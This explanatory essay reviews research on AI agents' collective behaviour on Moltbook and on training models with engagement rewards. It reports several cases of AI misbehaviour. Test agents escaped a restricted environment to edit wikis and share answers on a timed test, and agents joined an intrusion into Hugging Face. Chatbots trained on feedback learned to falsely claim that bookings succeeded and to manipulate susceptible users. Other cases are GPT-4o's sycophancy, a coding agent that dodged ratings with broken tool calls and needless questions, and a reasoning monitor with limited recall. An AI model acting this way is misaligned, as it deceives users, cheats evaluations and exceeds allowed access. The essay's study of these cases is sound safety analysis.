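The two sets of findings can also both be true. Suppose an agent with a gardening persona writes a post about machine consciousness that gets 20 upvotes, then spends a week posting about token prices. The agent drifted from its persona after a reward by Feng and colleagues' measure, but it didn't learn from the reward by Li and colleagues' measure, because it didn't write more about consciousness.

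Posts within a community of AI agents can resemble one another for reasons other than shared norms. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within 189 busy submolts, and a language model judged that at least one group showed a clear shared pattern in 130 of the submolts (69%). Li and colleagues found that posts became more alike during the site's first three days and then stopped converging. A gardening community's posts, for example, may be alike from the start because they are about gardening or because many agents run similar models.

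Agents' reactions to a flood of automated posts that created digital tokens are better evidence of a norm. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in submolts that had nothing to do with such tokens, and 34% of them were complaints. The agents expressed disapproval, as people do when someone breaks an injunctive norm. But the models may have learned from their training data to object to spam, in which case the disapproval didn't develop on Moltbook.

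Neither team tested whether groups of agents moved apart in their opinions or came to dislike one another. The closest evidence is that 13.7% of comments were hostile under posts that attacked another agent, compared with 3.6% under other posts. This difference may arise only because some topics provoke hostility in both posts and comments. Overall, agents' comments were less hostile than comments on Reddit.

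### Spam, owners and short records

Token posts complicate the comparison between the two studies. They made up 57% of posts in Feng and colleagues' data, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data ended. Li and colleagues also removed any post that had appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. An agent whose owner set it to create tokens that day would suddenly post much more and sound much less like its persona. If its most upvoted post had come earlier, upvotes would appear to have changed its behaviour.

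Spam affected the comments too. De Marzo and colleagues excluded from their analysis 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These posts were less than 1% of the total but held about half of the comments collected.

Faked votes are harder to find. The security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. An owner could have had their agents upvote one another. De Marzo and colleagues identified spam from the comments, so their filter could miss a post with faked votes and normal comments.

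People also influence what agents write, through their instructions or by intervening directly. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Ning Li finding that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. De Marzo and colleagues argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people directed most interactions one by one. That is probably right, but an agent can repeat a theme for weeks after a person gives it a single instruction.

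The early studies were also too short to detect a lasting change in norms. Eight months of data help, but the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week around the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Any change in the site's tone over that period could be due to most of the agents leaving.

### What an agent can remember

A vote can influence an agent's later posts only if information about it reaches the model. A person who gets 20 upvotes may remember them without trying, but a language model starts each task with only what it learned in training and the text it receives. Unless someone retrains the model on the votes, the agent's software has to save the score and include it in a later prompt.

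Suppose two Moltbook agents run the same model. The first agent's software saves the score of every post, and its owner has told it to become popular. The second agent's software saves no scores, and its owner has told it to write about gardening every hour. Both write a post about consciousness that gets 20 upvotes. Only the first agent has a record of the upvotes and a reason to write about consciousness again. If most agents on the site are like the second, a study of all the agents could find no response to votes even though some respond strongly.

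A model can take in only a limited amount of text. An agent that reads a long feed therefore has less room for notes about its own posts, and its software may shorten or drop the older notes. The agents in the letter game avoided this problem because their prompts always included their last five games and the points they had earned.

Li and colleagues similarly suggest that their results arise because an agent's model or initial instructions determine what it writes, and because Moltbook lacks a shared memory. But they didn't vary any of these factors. A direct test would be to run copies of the same agents with and without a record of their scores, then repeat this with different instructions.

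### Agents that copied what they saw

More recently, in May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made thousands of edits to a few small German wikis without being asked. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the public record of these edits in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. The agents had to answer timed questions and had discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside their restricted test environment. They used the pages to pass questions and answers to other agents taking the same test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing from earlier runs.

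The wikis had no votes or popularity ranking, only a list of recent edits with the newest first. The study covered 1,201 usernames, each roughly one agent. When an agent added to a page it hadn't edited before, its chance of choosing a particular page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits.

A page's current visibility affected agents' choices much more than its past popularity. Among pages that had attracted similar numbers of agents, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten recent edits as one with a single recent edit. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, they were about twice as likely to choose one that had already attracted a few agents as one that had attracted hardly any, but popularity beyond that made no difference.

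Attention still became very unequal because each edit moved a page back to the top of the list. A simple model closely matched the number of agents that met on each page. In the model, agents either start a page or pick one of the last 100 edits at random. A chronological feed can therefore concentrate attention if replying to something moves it back to the top.

Copying may not explain all of these choices. Agents that got the same task at about the same time needed the same page, so they might have chosen it even if they had ignored everyone else.

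The case for copying is stronger for the way agents wrote. Some called the fourth question "R4" and others called it "#4", and newcomers tended to use whichever form was already on the page. The researchers described this with the formula

$$P(A)=\mu_A+(1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

where ρ is the share of earlier uses on the page that took form A. The number $\mu_A$ is the chance that an agent writes A even if it sees only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. For names invented on the wiki, the two numbers added up to 0.09 on average. For habits such as capital letters, they added up to 0.28.

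If the two numbers are equal and a page contains only form A, the next agent uses A about 96% of the time when A is an invented name and 86% of the time when it is a habit. By van de Rijt's test, A's lead should shrink in both cases because both chances are below 100%, but much more slowly for an invented name. The first writer can therefore have a lasting influence on new terms.

Different pages developed different conventions. When the usual form on a page differed from the usual form in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that commenting on a post had no effect on what an agent wrote later. But the wiki agents were adding to a page whose text they could see, while Li and colleagues looked at an agent's next 20 posts, when the text it had commented on may no longer have been in its prompt. Both results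 make sense if agents are influenced mainly by what they are currently reading. (The wiki's records don't show what each agent read, only what it could have read.)

A norm among such agents can outlast the agents themselves. One test for norm drift on a forum for people is to follow its original members. That would be hard on the wiki, where nearly all the original agents were gone within hours and the conventions survived in the text they left behind. Changing or deleting that text might therefore change a norm faster than it would among people, who remember how things used to be done.

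In July 2026, many OpenAI agents joined, through shared messages, in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. De Marzo and colleagues refer to the incident only briefly and mention no votes or ranking. Like the wiki, it is therefore better evidence that agents respond to one another's messages than that popularity signals influence them.

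## Training AI agents on engagement

A language model doesn't remember votes as a person does, so a score affects an agent's later behaviour only if a person or program saves it or acts on it. The agent's software can save the score in memory, someone can change the agent's standing instructions because of it, an owner can keep the agents that score well and drop the rest, or a developer can train the model on it.

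### Four channels from reward to behaviour

| Channel | What changes | How fast | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Saved records of past tasks | By the next task | Until someone deletes the records or newer ones crowd them out |
| Prompt | Instructions the model reads at every task | By the next task | Until someone rewrites them |
| Selection | Which agents or versions stay in use | After each comparison, often days or weeks | As long as the winners stay in use |
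| Training | The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output | Hours to weeks | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |

Suppose a customer-service agent saves every conversation with the customer's rating and looks up similar ones before it replies. Conversations that ended in a refund got the best ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes this as memory turning into a source of bias.

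Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested seven models on 40 cases of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated actions that had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business. They never did so without the record. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows that stored ratings can mislead an agent but not how often they do in practice.

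Some agents also rewrite their own instructions. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let personal assistants revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks, then gave them new tasks in which those revisions could do harm. The revised agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while otherwise identical unrevised agents failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests that only the revised agents would fail, which partly explains the gap. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, the failure rate was 32% for revised agents and 24% for unrevised ones. The feedback was about whether the agent had completed the task, not whether people liked it.

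Selection can change a population even if no individual agent changes. Suppose 10 of an owner's 100 agents exaggerate, and exaggerated posts get 20% more upvotes. Each week the owner replaces all the agents with copies, and the number of copies of each agent is proportional to the upvotes it received. The ratio of exaggerating to honest agents then grows by a factor of 1.2 a week. It starts at 1 to 9, reaches about 1 to 1 after 12 weeks, and is almost 9 to 1 after 24.

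Training has the widest reach, because it affects every copy of the model and deleting memories and prompts doesn't undo it. It used to be slow, but Cursor, which makes a coding agent called Composer, now describes turning its users' interactions into rewards and producing a new version of the model every five hours.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when training rewards only an audience's approval. They used two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience of 20 people, each with a different persona.

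For each item, the model being trained wrote two messages, and the audience members commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discarded the losing message and trained the model to produce the winning one, along with the reasoning that led to it. The text-feedback method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

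The table shows results for text feedback, which won slightly more approval on average. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
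| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across both models and both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post.

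The percentages in the abstract make the increases sound larger than they were. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is a substantial rise, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49 for Qwen. But Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation in sales was from about nine pitches to 13. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, although the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

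El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Some of the increase could therefore come from the extra training itself, regardless of which messages the audience preferred.

### How well a simulated audience stands in for a real one

El and Zou checked one simulated result with people by showing them pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained version, and asking which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated 55.9%.

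This is good evidence that the simulation predicted people's approval of sales pitches. It doesn't show that real customers would reward deception, because people who only read a description can't find out that the case isn't silicone. A buyer could find out, and might return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication and so reduce the problem. They didn't compare the simulation with people's judgements for elections or social media.

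The harm also depended on how the researchers simulated the audience. When the personas had demographic details such as age, education and income instead of life stories, the trained models received about as much approval as before or more. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harms from training for approval therefore depend on what the particular audience rewards, and a real audience might reward something else.

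### Finding the users who can be fooled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with simulated users who reward different things. The researchers repeatedly trained chatbots on these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One chatbot handled travel bookings with a tool that always failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

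In another setting, users talked about personal problems, and a few gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. If two users in 100 reward encouragement and the other 98 reward honest advice, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, but one that can identify the two and encourage only them gets all 100. The trained model learned to tell users apart in this way even when only 2% were susceptible, and it behaved normally with the rest.

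Carroll's earlier work found that recommenders had a similar incentive to change users' tastes. The newer experiment also used simulated users, so it could show that training can produce manipulation but not how many real users would reward it.

Developers have since published results from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. They built a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart reward a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and giving it a larger weight increased them by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies.

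The chatbot became more cheerful, and its helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. It also began to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and in some conversations the chatbot said it in every reply. This is much milder than the manipulation in the simulations, but the cause is the same, since the model learned to earn the reaction rather than to improve what the reaction was supposed to measure.

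### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

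User approval influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update as well as the model's training. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings, and it released the model.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, to reduce the effect quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

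The thumbs-up data can't be treated as the only cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from rewarding approval. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for users' well-being, calls it a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that it arises mainly in earlier training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text and then to imitate example answers. Both could be partly right, since a reward can strengthen a tendency it didn't create. But if most of the tendency comes from the earlier stages, removing thumbs-up data would leave much of it in place.

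### What developers can do and platforms can't

The GPT-4o case can also count as evidence that the problem is manageable. A developer chooses the rewards, can run thousands of tests on the same model before release, and can keep an exact copy of the previous version. A platform can't restore its users to how they were before they saw its feed. When Gauthier and colleagues turned off X's algorithm, for example, people's political views didn't move back.

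Restoring an earlier model is the most dependable of these safeguards, but someone has to notice the problem first. OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was obvious to many people. A model that manipulates only 2% of its users would be much harder to catch. Restoring the earlier model also doesn't fix problems outside the model. If an agent has saved a bad rule about refunds in its memory, the earlier model will read the same rule. Restoring it also can't undo what users did on the newer model's advice.

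The evidence for filtering is weaker. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them. Adding examples of safe behaviour barely helped, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Han and colleagues found that people rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones. Filtering out such cases helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

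Audits work best when they test for the right fault and their results can block a release. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with its model, but the company released it anyway because its ratings were good. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

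A developer can also monitor agents after release. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. It caught 56 of 79 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of failures caused by tools the agents had written, because the fault could be in the tool's code while the reasoning looked harmless. They tested the monitor on only one model.

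Frequent retraining leaves less time for testing by hand but lets developers release fixes sooner. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad ratings, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor found both behaviours only after the agent had begun learning from real users.

These safeguards also depend on who does the training. El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, which rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. Qwen and Llama are open-weight models, which anyone can download and train without the developer's approval.

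### When other agents cast the votes

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor all used feedback from people, so their results don't show what happens when agents learn from one another's votes. El and Zou came closer to testing this, because every vote in their training came from a language model, but they didn't deploy the trained models.

Agents' votes could affect deployed agents without any retraining. Someone running several agents on Moltbook might keep the ones with the most karma, or rewrite an agent's instructions after one of its posts does well. Researchers have analysed the site's public posts and votes, but that data wouldn't reveal these decisions.

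Online shopping could create a more direct feedback loop. El and Zou point out that if AI assistants do people's buying, sellers will train their own agents to persuade those assistants, and a simulated audience will then closely resemble the real one. Each purchase would give the seller feedback from an agent. If most assistants used the same model, a false claim that fooled one would probably fool the rest, and the seller's next round of training would reward that claim.
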